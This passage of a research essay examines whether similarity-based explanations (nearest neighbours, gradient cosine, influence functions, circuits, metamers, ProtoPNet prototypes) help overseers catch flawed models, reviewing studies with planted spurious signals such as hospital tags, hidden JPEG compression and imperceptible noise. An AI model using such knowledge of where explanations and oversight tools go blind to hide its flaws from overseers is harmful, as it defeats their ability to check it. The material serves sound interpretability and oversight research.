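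*Tell me you love me* (Titelbaum, 2010) offers a diagnosis that is easier to apply to models. Roxanne conducts a "no-lose investigation", which can support the claim that her gas gauge is reliable but can never undermine it. She uses the gauge's reading to decide how much gas there is, so no reading could have counted against the gauge. An overseer can examine an explanation the same way, by working out whether it could have come out differently if the prediction had been wrong.

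The main reply to these worries is that circular support can be harmless when nobody doubts the source. Alston argues that people can have justified beliefs about goldfinches without first having a justified belief that perception is reliable. If so, those beliefs could together make a good case that perception is reliable. That case still cannot persuade someone who doubts perception, because they would not accept its premises. Michael Bergmann, whose 2004 paper the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that this doubt is what makes the circularity harmful. A reason to distrust a source also undermines any belief that comes from it, including any used to defend it. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) similarly argues, with qualifications, that consulting a doubtful source about its own reliability is no worse than consulting it about anything else.

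The reply does not cover Roxanne's case. She has no doubts about her gauge, but she also has no idea whether it is reliable, and it still seems wrong that she could find out by this method.

A doctor who has good independent reasons to trust the arthritis network could use the neighbours harmlessly, for example to look up how similar patients responded to treatment. An overseer cannot justify using them in the same way, because their task is to judge whether the model can be trusted, so they either doubt it or are in Roxanne's position.

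An overseer can still learn from the neighbours by examining them critically. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts dogmatically believing a witness who merely claims to be reliable with critically examining a rich body of the witness's testimony, which can be a fair way to judge the witness. The overseer can likewise look at the two X-rays directly, just as Roxanne could check the tank with a dipstick. The reasoning becomes circular when the overseer accepts the network's judgement that the two are similar and counts it as evidence that the network is right.

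### Similar in what respect?

Part of the problem lies in the word "similar". The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in a 1972 essay, *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, that calling two things similar tells us very little until we say how they are similar, since any two things have something in common. Two suitcases at an airport may be alike to the pilot, who cares about their weight, but quite different to the passengers who own them.

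A similarity-based explanation shows the pair and leaves the respect unnamed, so the overseer has to supply it. Shown two X-rays and the word "arthritis", most people would assume that the respect is disease. For the arthritis network it is the tag. If we name it, the argument for the diagnosis becomes:

1. Both patients' images carry the hospital tag.
2. The training patient has arthritis.
3. Patients whose images carry the tag usually have arthritis.
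4. Therefore, the new patient probably has arthritis.

The premise about tagged patients is now an ordinary claim about the world, and a radiologist can reject it without knowing anything about the network. It happened to be true of the training set. Naming the respect in which the cases are similar therefore removes the circularity, although it does not make the argument good. We would still need to name a respect if we changed the measure of similarity, because every measure builds in a choice about which respects matter.

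Hanawa and colleagues discuss a milder case. A model that sorts pictures into animals and vehicles might explain why it classified a cat as an animal by showing a frog. Some users would accept this, perhaps because both have eyes, but others would find it illogical. Hanawa and colleagues conclude that a good method should show another cat. This makes the explanation more convincing to everyone, but it still does not reveal which features the model used. If every cat photograph in the training set included a sofa, the model could have relied on the sofa, and the second cat would be just as convincing.

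### Three tests of similarity measures

The cat and frog come from one of three tests that Hanawa and colleagues used to compare 14 measures of similarity. They ran the tests on six datasets of images, texts and tables, with logistic regression and neural networks, using 500 test inputs in each of ten runs. They describe the tests as minimal requirements, so failing one is a reason to avoid a measure, but a measure that passes all three is not necessarily good.

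The model randomization test checks whether a similarity measure is faithful to the model. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples by similarity to a test input, first with a trained model and then with an untrained one whose parameters were random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure depends very little on what the model learned. Comparing raw inputs, such as pixels, always fails, with a rank correlation of 1, because it doesn't use the model. Combining the representations from all layers also failed, with a correlation of nearly 0.8 on handwritten digits. Last-layer distance passed, although its correlation reached about 0.6 on one dataset.

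The other two tests concern plausibility. As before, the identical class test requires the most similar training example to have the predicted label. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a model to tell them apart. The most similar training example then had to come from the same original class as the test input. For example, if cats and frogs were both in class A, a cat had to be matched with a cat. This test used only inputs that the model classified correctly.

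| Measure | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last layer, Euclidean distance | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, cosine version | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
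| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The two scores are average success rates. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, which had the highest average on both. Its subclass scores were at least 0.97 on handwritten digits but between 0.39 and 0.54 on CIFAR-10.

Influence functions did badly because a few examples with very long gradients dominated the rankings, as in the comparison by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. The cosine version scored much better. Leaving out an example from another class can change the loss a lot, so the low score does not mean that influence functions fail at their own task.

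### Why gradient cosine agrees with the prediction

A measure can do very well on the class test even when the model is usually wrong. Gradient cosine scored 1.00 on a logistic regression that classified only 35% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It scored 1.00 again when Hanawa and colleagues required all ten of the most similar examples to share the predicted class. They suggest that several such examples can make users more confident in an output, but here users would have seen ten for each prediction, and about two-thirds of the predictions were wrong.

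By the gradient formula, the cosine between two examples' gradients at the output layer equals the cosine between their errors times the cosine between their representations. An error (p − y) has a negative or zero entry for the label and positive or zero entries for the other classes. If two examples have the same label, every product of matching entries is positive or zero, so the cosine between their errors cannot be negative. If the labels differ, each error's label entry is multiplied by a positive entry in the other error, which lowers the cosine, often below zero.

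For example, a model might give a new image probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for frog. It predicts "cat", so the method uses "cat" as the label and the error is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The training set contains two images:

- a dog with exactly the same representation as the new image, and therefore the same probabilities, so its error is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2);
- a cat whose representation has a cosine of only 0.2 with the new image's, and whose error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

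The cosine between the errors is −0.77 for the dog and almost 1 for the cat. Multiplying each by the cosine between the representations gives the scores in the top row below. The bottom row shows the scores when we give the method the label "dog" for the new image instead.

| Label used for the new image | Score of the identical dog | Score of the distant cat | Example shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (the prediction) | −0.77 | 0.20 | cat |
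| Dog | 1.00 | −0.16 | dog |

The training set contains an image that the model cannot distinguish from the new one, and its label is "dog". This is about the best evidence against the prediction "cat" that a training set could contain, but gradient cosine ranks it below a cat that barely resembles the new image. The method takes the predicted label as input and returns an example with the same label, so it would have supported "dog" just as readily if it had been given that label instead.

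The networks in the study had many layers, so the formula does not cover their full gradients. But Hanawa and colleagues found that the cosine between errors also separated the classes in a deep network. The error cosine alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so gradient cosine's success on that test must come from the rest of the gradient. The subclass score is therefore better evidence that the examples reflect what the model has learned about the images.

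An agreeing example should raise an overseer's confidence only to the extent that it appears more often when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. For the logistic regression, an agreeing example appears every time, whether the prediction is right or wrong, so the chance that a prediction is right is 35% both before and after the overseer sees the example. This is very close to what Titelbaum calls a no-lose investigation.

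A similarity measure that scores lower on the class test can be more useful. For a small CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 72%, the nearest example by last-layer cosine similarity had the predicted label 78% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that this happened for 88% of the correct predictions and 52% of the wrong ones. A neighbour that agreed would raise the chance that the prediction is right from 72% to 81%, and one that disagreed would lower it to 39%. The class test counts disagreement as a failure, but it may be the most useful result the method can give an overseer looking for mistakes.

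### Replacing the output layer with neighbours

Distance between representations is calculated without the predicted label, so the measure does not build in agreement between the prediction and the nearest training example's label in the same way. But this agreement still increases in layers closer to the output. Yadav and Chaudhuri took 1,000 test images from each of two datasets and checked how often the nearest training image had the label that the network predicted. Agreement rose from 96.2% at the first layer they tested to 99.8% at the last for handwritten digits, and from 32.8% to 88.1% for CIFAR-10.

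Yadav and Chaudhuri recommend the last layer because its neighbours match the network's decisions best. This is a good reason if the aim is to describe the network. But with 99.8% agreement, the neighbours can rarely help an overseer notice that a prediction is wrong. Neighbours from early layers disagree with the network far more often, but much of that disagreement arises only because those layers have done little to separate the classes.

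If neighbours agree with the network so often, they could make the predictions themselves. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) trained language models as usual, then replaced the output layer with simpler rules, including a vote among the nearest training examples. They tested three models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nearest-neighbour vote changed accuracy by between −0.77 and +0.96 percentage points.

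This largely answers Dodge's objection that neighbours do not justify the decision of a model that never looks them up. The new system does look them up, and they determine its output, so "This statement is toxic because most of these similar statements were" describes how it decided. Su and colleagues add that the examples explain only the new system. Its accuracy is close to the original network's, but it can give a different answer for any particular input.

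The replacement makes the description exact, but it gives no more reason to trust the answer, because the vote still takes place in a space that the original training shaped. If that training had put tagged patients together, the tagged healthy patient would still have arthritic neighbours, and their votes would now directly produce the wrong answer.

One of Su and colleagues' experiments shows how much remains hidden in the representation. They looked for training examples whose removal would change a decision, so that people could contest the decision. With nearest neighbours, they always found a set of such examples, with a median size of 211 for toxic statements and about 78 for the sentence task. But they removed the examples only from the vote and did not change the representation, which had already learned from the full training set. Successfully contesting an example in this way therefore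 removes its vote but not its influence on what counts as similar.

### Should an explanation repeat the model's mistakes?

An explanation that describes a model should reproduce the model's mistakes. If the arthritis network gives a wrong diagnosis and the explanation points to the right one, the explanation has left out whatever caused the mistake. Researchers who study circuits, a different kind of explanation, recently tested how well their explanations reproduce a model's mistakes.

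A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly accounts for how the network performs a task. To test one, researchers switch off the rest of the network, for instance by replacing its activations with averages, and check whether the circuit gives the same answers as the full network. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues made this check separately for inputs that the full model got right and inputs that it got wrong.

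The main example was GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to". The right continuation is Anna, the name that appears only once. The model chose the wrong name for 884 of 100,000 sentences. When activations outside the circuits were replaced with averages, the circuits gave the same answer as the model in 97.3% to 99.5% of the cases it got right, but in only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Guessing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half of the mistakes.

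Mistakes were so rare that this problem barely affected the usual scores. A circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand matched 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its mistakes, for an overall agreement of almost 99%. Some of the automated methods were designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, but still matched mistakes less often than right answers.

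The gap did not appear in every case. On a task about documenting computer code, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the mistakes and 65.6% of the right answers. Mistakes also tend to be close calls, which a small change can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes only with right answers that were equally close, the gap shrank or disappeared in several tests on science questions, but it remained in every test on the names task.

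They then restored some of the handmade circuit's missing parts at 63 positions. This raised the share of mistakes it reproduced on new sentences from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored parts carried information about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with information from a sentence that had "snack" as the object, the circuit switched to the right name for 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced. What Tom gives doesn't affect which name is correct, so the original circuit had left out an irrelevant influence, much like the hospital tag, that caused many of the mistakes.

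The same check would be useful for nearest neighbours. An agreement rate of 88.1% could come from a network that is right 95% of the time and whose neighbours match 92% of its right answers but only 14% of its mistakes. Those neighbours would seem to describe the network well but would miss most of the mistakes an overseer needs to find. The neighbours of Dong and colleagues' digit network were more accurate than the network itself, so they must have matched its mistakes less often than its right answers.

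Gradient cosine would do very well on a check of whether it reproduces the model's mistakes, but only because it receives the predicted label. It can match an input misclassified as "cat" with an example of a cat without capturing anything about why the model was wrong. Reproducing mistakes is informative only when the method has to do so without being given the predicted label, as a circuit or a vote among neighbours does.

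## Which flaws leave no trace in the model's similarities?

An explanation can reproduce a mistake only if the cause of the mistake affects the measure of similarity. The hospital tag does, because it makes tagged patients count as more similar to each other. But when a network goes wrong because of something it leaves out, an overseer may find no sign of the mistake in its similarities.

### Two inputs at the same point

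Suppose two tagged patients have healthy joints, but one has a bone tumour. The arthritis network represents each patient only as (3t, d), and neither number depends on the tumour, so both patients are at (3, 0.1). They are the same distance from every training patient, so they have the same neighbours. Any other calculation from these two numbers would also give the same result for both patients. In symbols, if h(x) = h(x′), then g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) for every function g.

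Information theory has a more general version of this, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much learning B reduces our uncertainty about A, and it is zero if B tells us nothing about A. Let Y be whether the patient has a tumour, X the X-ray, H the network's representation of the X-ray, and E an explanation calculated from H, with the training set held fixed. Then

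I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X).

Each step can lose information about the tumour but cannot add any. If tumours are equally common at every combination of t and d, then I(Y; H) and I(Y; E) are both zero.

The inequality limits only which neighbours the method picks. A radiologist who looks at the new X-ray may well notice the tumour. But whether the neighbour also has a tumour is a matter of chance, so the choice of neighbour doesn't draw attention to the one in the new X-ray.

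The tag is different because adding it to an image can change the network's scores only by changing the representation from which the network computes them. Any spurious signal that the model uses is therefore present in its representations, so similarities can in principle reveal it. They cannot reveal that the model ignores a relevant distinction, because that distinction is missing from the representations. The same network can have both flaws. If the arthritis network relied on the tag alone, its similarities would reflect neither worn joints nor tumours.

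### What earlier layers and gradients keep

This limit applies to one layer at a time. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that when two inputs have the same activations at one stage of a network that passes data in one direction, no later stage can recover the difference. Earlier stages may still separate them, so an overseer can look for neighbours in earlier layers, although many of the differences there have little to do with the task.

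Gradient methods can also keep what the last layer drops. The output layer alone doesn't help, because its gradient is (p − y)hᵀ, which is the same for two inputs with the same representation and label. But suppose an earlier layer of the arthritis network has three activations, a = (t, d, f), where f is 1 if the image shows a tumour, and the next layer gives f a weight of zero. If δ is the error signal passed back to this layer, the layer adds the following to the gradient similarity between two patients:

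(δ·δ′) × (tt′ + dd′ + ff′).

The term ff′ is 1 when both patients have tumours, so the tumour affects the score even though the network does not use it, because a training step on a patient with a tumour would move the weight of f away from zero. Gradient similarity reflects both what a network uses now and what it could learn from an example. In a large network, however, ff′ would be one term among millions and might not change which training example ranks first.

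### Language models rarely merge two prompts

For language models, the exact limit hardly ever applies. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard language model with random starting parameters will, with probability one, give any two different prompts different representations at the last token, and that training preserves this. They also compared 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion comparisons in all, and found no two with the same representation. Their algorithm recovered 20-token prompts without error from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2. They conclude that if a method fails to find something in the activations, it isn't because the information is missing.

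Rounding can give different inputs identical activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact matches in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but some with rounding to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

Two representations don't have to be identical to have the same nearest neighbour. If they are a distance ε apart, their distances to any training example differ by at most ε. So they share a nearest neighbour whenever the second-closest example to one of them is more than 2ε farther away than the closest. The representations of two prompts can differ enough for an algorithm to recover the exact text of each, but far too little to affect which example an overseer sees.

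### A mouse among the cats

Researchers who try to detect unfamiliar inputs call this problem feature collapse. Many of their methods measure how far a new input's representation is from those of the training data and treat a large distance as a warning. These methods give no warning if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the model will then be confident about both.

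Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a mouse. In earlier layers, the mouse is still far from the cats, but by the last layer before the output the difference has collapsed, and the network labels the mouse "cat". An explanation based on similarity at that layer would show a cat. The error is easy to see with a mouse, but an equivalent error in an X-ray may be much harder to notice.

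Ordinary training encourages this. If training continues after the network already classifies its training images correctly, the representations within each class tend to converge towards a single point. The differences between one cat and another then fade, and which cat is nearest becomes almost arbitrary. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a classifier may discard much of its input because exploiting spurious correlations can improve performance on the training data. One shortcut can therefore cause both kinds of flaw, because training does little to make the network represent the joint when the tag is enough to predict arthritis.

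Jimenez and Katzfuss leave the network unchanged and use an earlier layer, choosing the one that best separates the classes among those where variation within classes still makes up more than 20% of the total. Others change the training. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), training the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it did not prevent collapse. Limiting how much the network could shrink or stretch distances did reduce collapse, mostly because of connections that carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

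### Searching for what a model ignores

No calculation on a representation can show what it leaves out, but we can search for different inputs that have the same representation and see how they differ. Such inputs are called metamers, a term from colour vision research, where physically different mixtures of light can look identical.

To make metamers for neural networks, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations for a natural image at a chosen stage. They then adjusted random noise step by step, without changing the network, until it produced nearly the same activations. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of training images matched each other, and if the network put it in the same class as the original. People then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, such as types of animal or object.

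For all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and at the last stages they did little better than guessing. Many of these late-stage images looked like noise. Late-stage metamers from speech networks also sounded like noise to people trying to identify a word. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise. Training on images altered to fool the network made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images.

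If a metamer of a dog photograph looks like noise to people but matches the photograph's activations at the last layer, a nearest-neighbour search at that layer will return nearly the same images for both. An overseer who asked why the network called the noise a dog would see pictures of dogs.

The network's own similarities cannot show whether a metamer reveals a flaw, because the metamer is constructed to be nearly the same as the original by that measure. Comparing pixels cannot show this either, because two photographs of the same dog also differ in their pixels, and a good classifier should ignore most of those differences. Someone has to decide whether the ignored difference matters for the task. Feather and colleagues therefore asked people to name the object instead of asking whether the two images looked the same. People can tell images apart by details irrelevant to the task, so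 even a network that ignored only what it should would fail a test of whether the images look identical.

Another network could do some of the screening. Other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard image network, and across metamers from different networks and stages, their recognition rates closely tracked people's. Feather and colleagues infer that much of what each network ignores is specific to that network. Consistent with this, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that models can do the same task while discarding different irrelevant information, and *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) finds that metamers matched to several networks at once are easier to recognise. But this screening would miss any distinction that all the networks ignore.

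The noisy images show that some inputs a network treats as equal look absurd, but others may look realistic. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator trained on natural images to search for pictures that changed a network's activations at one layer as much as possible while keeping the response of a single output unit roughly steady. For standard networks, the pictures were easier to recognise when the change was made in deeper layers, where it mainly altered texture and pose. This search was less strict than the metamer test because only one unit had to stay steady, and its generator favoured realistic pictures. Realistic pictures are the better test for a hospital, because they are closer to the X-rays its network will receive. A radiologist could notice tumours appearing and disappearing across realistic images that the arthritis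 network treats as equal.

Metamers made this way also reveal little about which differences people ignore. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly by changing an image in several directions and asking people, trial by trial, whether they can tell the changed image from the original.

### Distinctions that are used but faint

A model can also use a distinction that barely affects its similarities. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two separate questions about lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports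 that the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the answer to the hard one accounted for only about 5%.

The share of variance matters because it is also the share of the average squared distance. For one coordinate, let a and b be its values for two inputs picked independently at random. Then

E(a − b)² = E(a²) + E(b²) − 2E(a)E(b) = 2[E(a²) − E(a)²] = 2 Var(a).

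The average squared distance between two representations is twice their variance summed over all coordinates. If a representation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, one for each feature and one for everything else, each part contributes the same share of the average squared distance as it does of the variance.

Suppose the average squared distance is 100, with 50 from the easy feature, 5 from the hard one and 45 from everything else. Each feature has the same value in about half of all pairs, and then it adds nothing. When the values differ, it must add twice its average, which is 100 for the easy feature and 10 for the hard one. A training example's average squared distance from a new input is therefore:

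| Training example | Easy feature | Hard feature | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches on both | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Matches on the easy feature only | 0 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Matches on the hard feature only | 100 | 0 | 45 | 145 |
| Matches on neither | 100 | 10 | 45 | 155 |

An example that differs from the input on the easy feature will almost never be the nearest, but one that differs on the hard feature can be, because it needs to be only 10 closer in everything else. The neighbours will therefore usually share the input's answer to the easy question, but they will share its answer to the hard one much less reliably.

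The network can still answer the hard question perfectly because the output layer can give the faint feature a larger weight, but distance doesn't depend on these weights. Gradient similarity at the output layer has the same problem because it multiplies the errors by h·h′, in which strongly represented features count for more.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the networks used both features. When they moved the representations along the direction for one feature, the network's answer about that feature flipped for every test input, while its answer about the other feature stayed the same unless the move was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller move, as we would expect if that feature takes up less space in the representations.

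They also mapped the representations with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. The hard feature was easier to see in these maps than in a map of the two directions with the most variance, where it hardly showed. But as the networks learned more easy features, the hard one became difficult to find in the t-SNE maps, while the easy ones formed clear clusters. This is some of the most relevant evidence about nearest neighbours, and it suggests that a faint feature may show up among a few others but not among many.

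Comparing whole networks can also mislead. A network that computed both features had nearly the same pattern of similarities as one that computed only the easy feature. An overseer who compared a suspect model with a trusted one in this way could conclude that they worked alike, even though the suspect model followed an extra rule. Cosine distance gave similar results.

This is partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A complicated feature can also be computed in several ways, so its variance may be spread over more directions. Rarity had a similar effect, as a feature present in 10% of the training data took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of it. A spurious signal that seldom appears, or that depends on a complicated combination of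 details, could therefore take up little variance even if the model relies on it. But in one experiment with images of single objects, networks with skip connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn.

### Does this happen in language and speech models?

In language models, one direction can account for almost all of the distance between activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured activations in the middle layers of ten models. In each model, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, because a few positions in a text have enormous activations. By the calculation above, that direction also accounts for almost all of the average squared distance in the most extreme model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

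A few extreme positions can dominate the average while ordinary words are still close to related words, so the average may exaggerate the effect on neighbours. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. An overseer could subtract this direction before measuring distances, much as Delisle and Tan do before training their own interpretability tool. That tool had seemed to account for 99.96% of Qwen's variance, but it missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

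Removing a known direction is easy, but nobody may have thought to look for a faint feature. An overseer who does know what to look for can often find it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one feature from a model's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary probes with a method that works in reverse, predicting the activations from known features to measure how much of the variance each explains. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers with some accuracy, but the sounds explained a negligible share of the variance. In those layers, a recording's nearest neighbours would probably be other recordings of the same speaker, whatever the person was saying.

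Shen and colleagues did not test whether the speech model uses the sounds, so their result is weaker evidence than the experiment with easy and hard features. They also warn that the shares depend on how richly they describe each feature. Still, the result shows that a feature can be readable without affecting distance much.

### Computing with encrypted representations

In the extreme case, a system could compute with information that its similarities do not reveal at all. Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A much simpler scheme hides a digit by adding a secret number and keeping only the last digit of the result. With the secrets 7 and 5, the digits 3 and 4 become 0 and 9. A computer without the secrets adds 0 and 9 to get 9. The owner subtracts both secrets to get −3, then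 adds 10 to return to a single digit, 7, the sum of 3 and 4. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation, not just addition.

With fresh random secrets, the distance between two encrypted digits is unrelated to the distance between the originals. Anyone with the secrets can still recover the digits, so this case differs from one where the model has discarded a distinction. Lampinen and colleagues use the example to show what is possible, not to suggest that neural networks encrypt their activations. They note that such encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why learned systems tend towards simpler formats. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found another possible constraint. In simple linear networks, networks can compute similar functions with different representations, and vice versa, but those that tolerate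 random changes to their parameters have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations.

Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that analysing representations is useless. The easy feature did affect the network's answers, and the two networks looked alike because they shared a computation. But an overseer cannot assume that the visible features are the only ones. A different measure of similarity may not fix this. Giving every direction equal weight would magnify noise, since all but two dimensions of the small network's representation must be irrelevant to its two answers. Experiments that change the activations can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose which features to test by using the same tools that favour strong ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, across many varied situations,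 and checking which parts the known features do not explain.

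## Do people see the flaw in the examples they are shown?

Even when a flaw affects a model's similarities, an overseer still has to notice it in the examples. Testing whether people do requires models with a flaw that the researchers know about and the participants don't. Adebayo and colleagues, who imagined the engineer with the X-ray network, built such models and tested explanations of them on 200 people.

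### Planting a flaw

They used three sets of images: hand X-rays, which a network sorts into five stages of bone age; knee X-rays, which it grades for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they altered the training images of one class by pasting in a hospital tag, adding stripes, or blurring the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

A network trained on these images might still ignore the added signal, so Adebayo and colleagues checked. They took images that had no signal and that the network put in another class, added the signal, and counted how often the network switched to the altered class. If adding the tag made the network switch 90 out of 100 hand X-rays to "pre-puberty", its "spurious score" was 0.9. They counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for any signal, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

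They then compared the explanations for flawed and normal networks in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares a flawed network's explanation of an image that contains the signal with the ideal explanation, which would blame the signal alone.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' explanations of images without the signal. If these are alike, an overseer who has only such images gets no warning.
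- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' explanations of images with the signal. If these are alike, an overseer may blame a normal network for a flaw it does not have.

Influence functions explain a model's output by ranking training images. Adebayo and colleagues summarised each ranking by the share of top images that belonged to the test image's true class, a variant of the identical class test. For all three signals, when the test image contained the signal, more of a flawed network's top training images contained it too, so someone who knew what to look for could have seen the evidence. When the test image did not contain the signal, the flawed network's rankings were not statistically distinguishable from the normal one's.

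The flawed networks also did better on the class measure. This makes sense, because if every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag, a ranking that puts tagged images first will also put pre-puberty images first. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure may therefore give "illusory confidence" in a flawed network. Heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, tended to raise false alarms instead, often highlighting the tag even when the network did not use it.

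### Why the overseer needs an image with the signal

An influence ranking starts from a test image that somebody chooses. If the image has no tag, the tag cannot make tagged training images rank higher, so an untagged healthy knee will bring up other untagged healthy knees whether or not the network is flawed. To discover the flaw, the overseer has to choose a tagged image, either by chance or because they already suspect the tag. They then have to notice that the top training images are tagged too, and realise that this matters.

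Overseers could also come across a tagged image by chance. If one test image in 100 has a tag, an overseer who examines 20 at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. If all the test images come from a hospital that does not use tags, the chance is zero.

### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

In the user study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend networks that identify dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned only a randomly chosen group that there might be spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that a user defines with sample images.

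The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Flawed network, uninformed | Flawed network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the flawed networks with any of the explanations. Influential training images lowered their median rating of flawed networks from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, but lowered the rating of normal networks by the same amount. The images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell good networks from bad ones. However, such coarse medians could hide a minority who spotted the signal.

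Only informed participants who were given TCAV scores rejected a flawed network. TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks to define, so it also depends on someone already suspecting the signal.

### Building "this looks like that" into the model

People might find it easier to judge a comparison that the model really makes. Prototype networks are designed to make such comparisons. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, introduced by Chaofan Chen and colleagues in 2019, classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. It can therefore explain an output by showing that the bird's head looks like a head in a training photograph.

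Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe the steps. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of representations, one for each patch. The model then compares each patch's representation z with a set of learned points called prototypes, each of which belongs to one class. The similarity between z and a prototype p is

s(z, p) = log[(‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)],

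where ‖z − p‖ is the Euclidean distance and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, the score is 9.2 at distance 0, 2.4 at distance 0.1, 0.7 at distance 1 and 0.1 at distance 10. For each prototype, the model keeps the score of the best-matching patch. A weighted sum of these scores gives the score for each class.

A prototype is a list of numbers, so people cannot view it as an image. At the end of training, the model replaces each prototype with the closest patch representation from the training images of its class, and can then display the patch that representation came from.

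ProtoPNet's prototypes determine its output, as the neighbours do in Su and colleagues' system, but two patches can still be close for reasons a person cannot see.

### The JPEG experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this with JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. From a dataset of 200 bird species, they picked 100 at random and heavily compressed the training images of those species. People can barely see the difference, but a model could use it to help predict the species. Something similar could happen by accident when developers collect images from several sources.

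They trained three ProtoPNets on this data. Then they took compressed test images that a network classified correctly, noted which prototype matched each one best, and gave the network the uncompressed versions. The scores for those prototypes fell sharply, and accuracy fell as well, although the compressed and uncompressed versions look almost identical. In the examples they show, the prototype and the matching patch look like similar parts of two birds, so an overseer would have had no hint that compression was responsible for much of the score.

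Hoffmann and colleagues also used noise too faint for people to see to make a network match a prototype of a bird's head with another bird's stomach, at a very high score. The network still named the right species. An overseer would notice this error at once because the pair looks absurd, so it is less worrying than the JPEG flaw, where the pair looks right.

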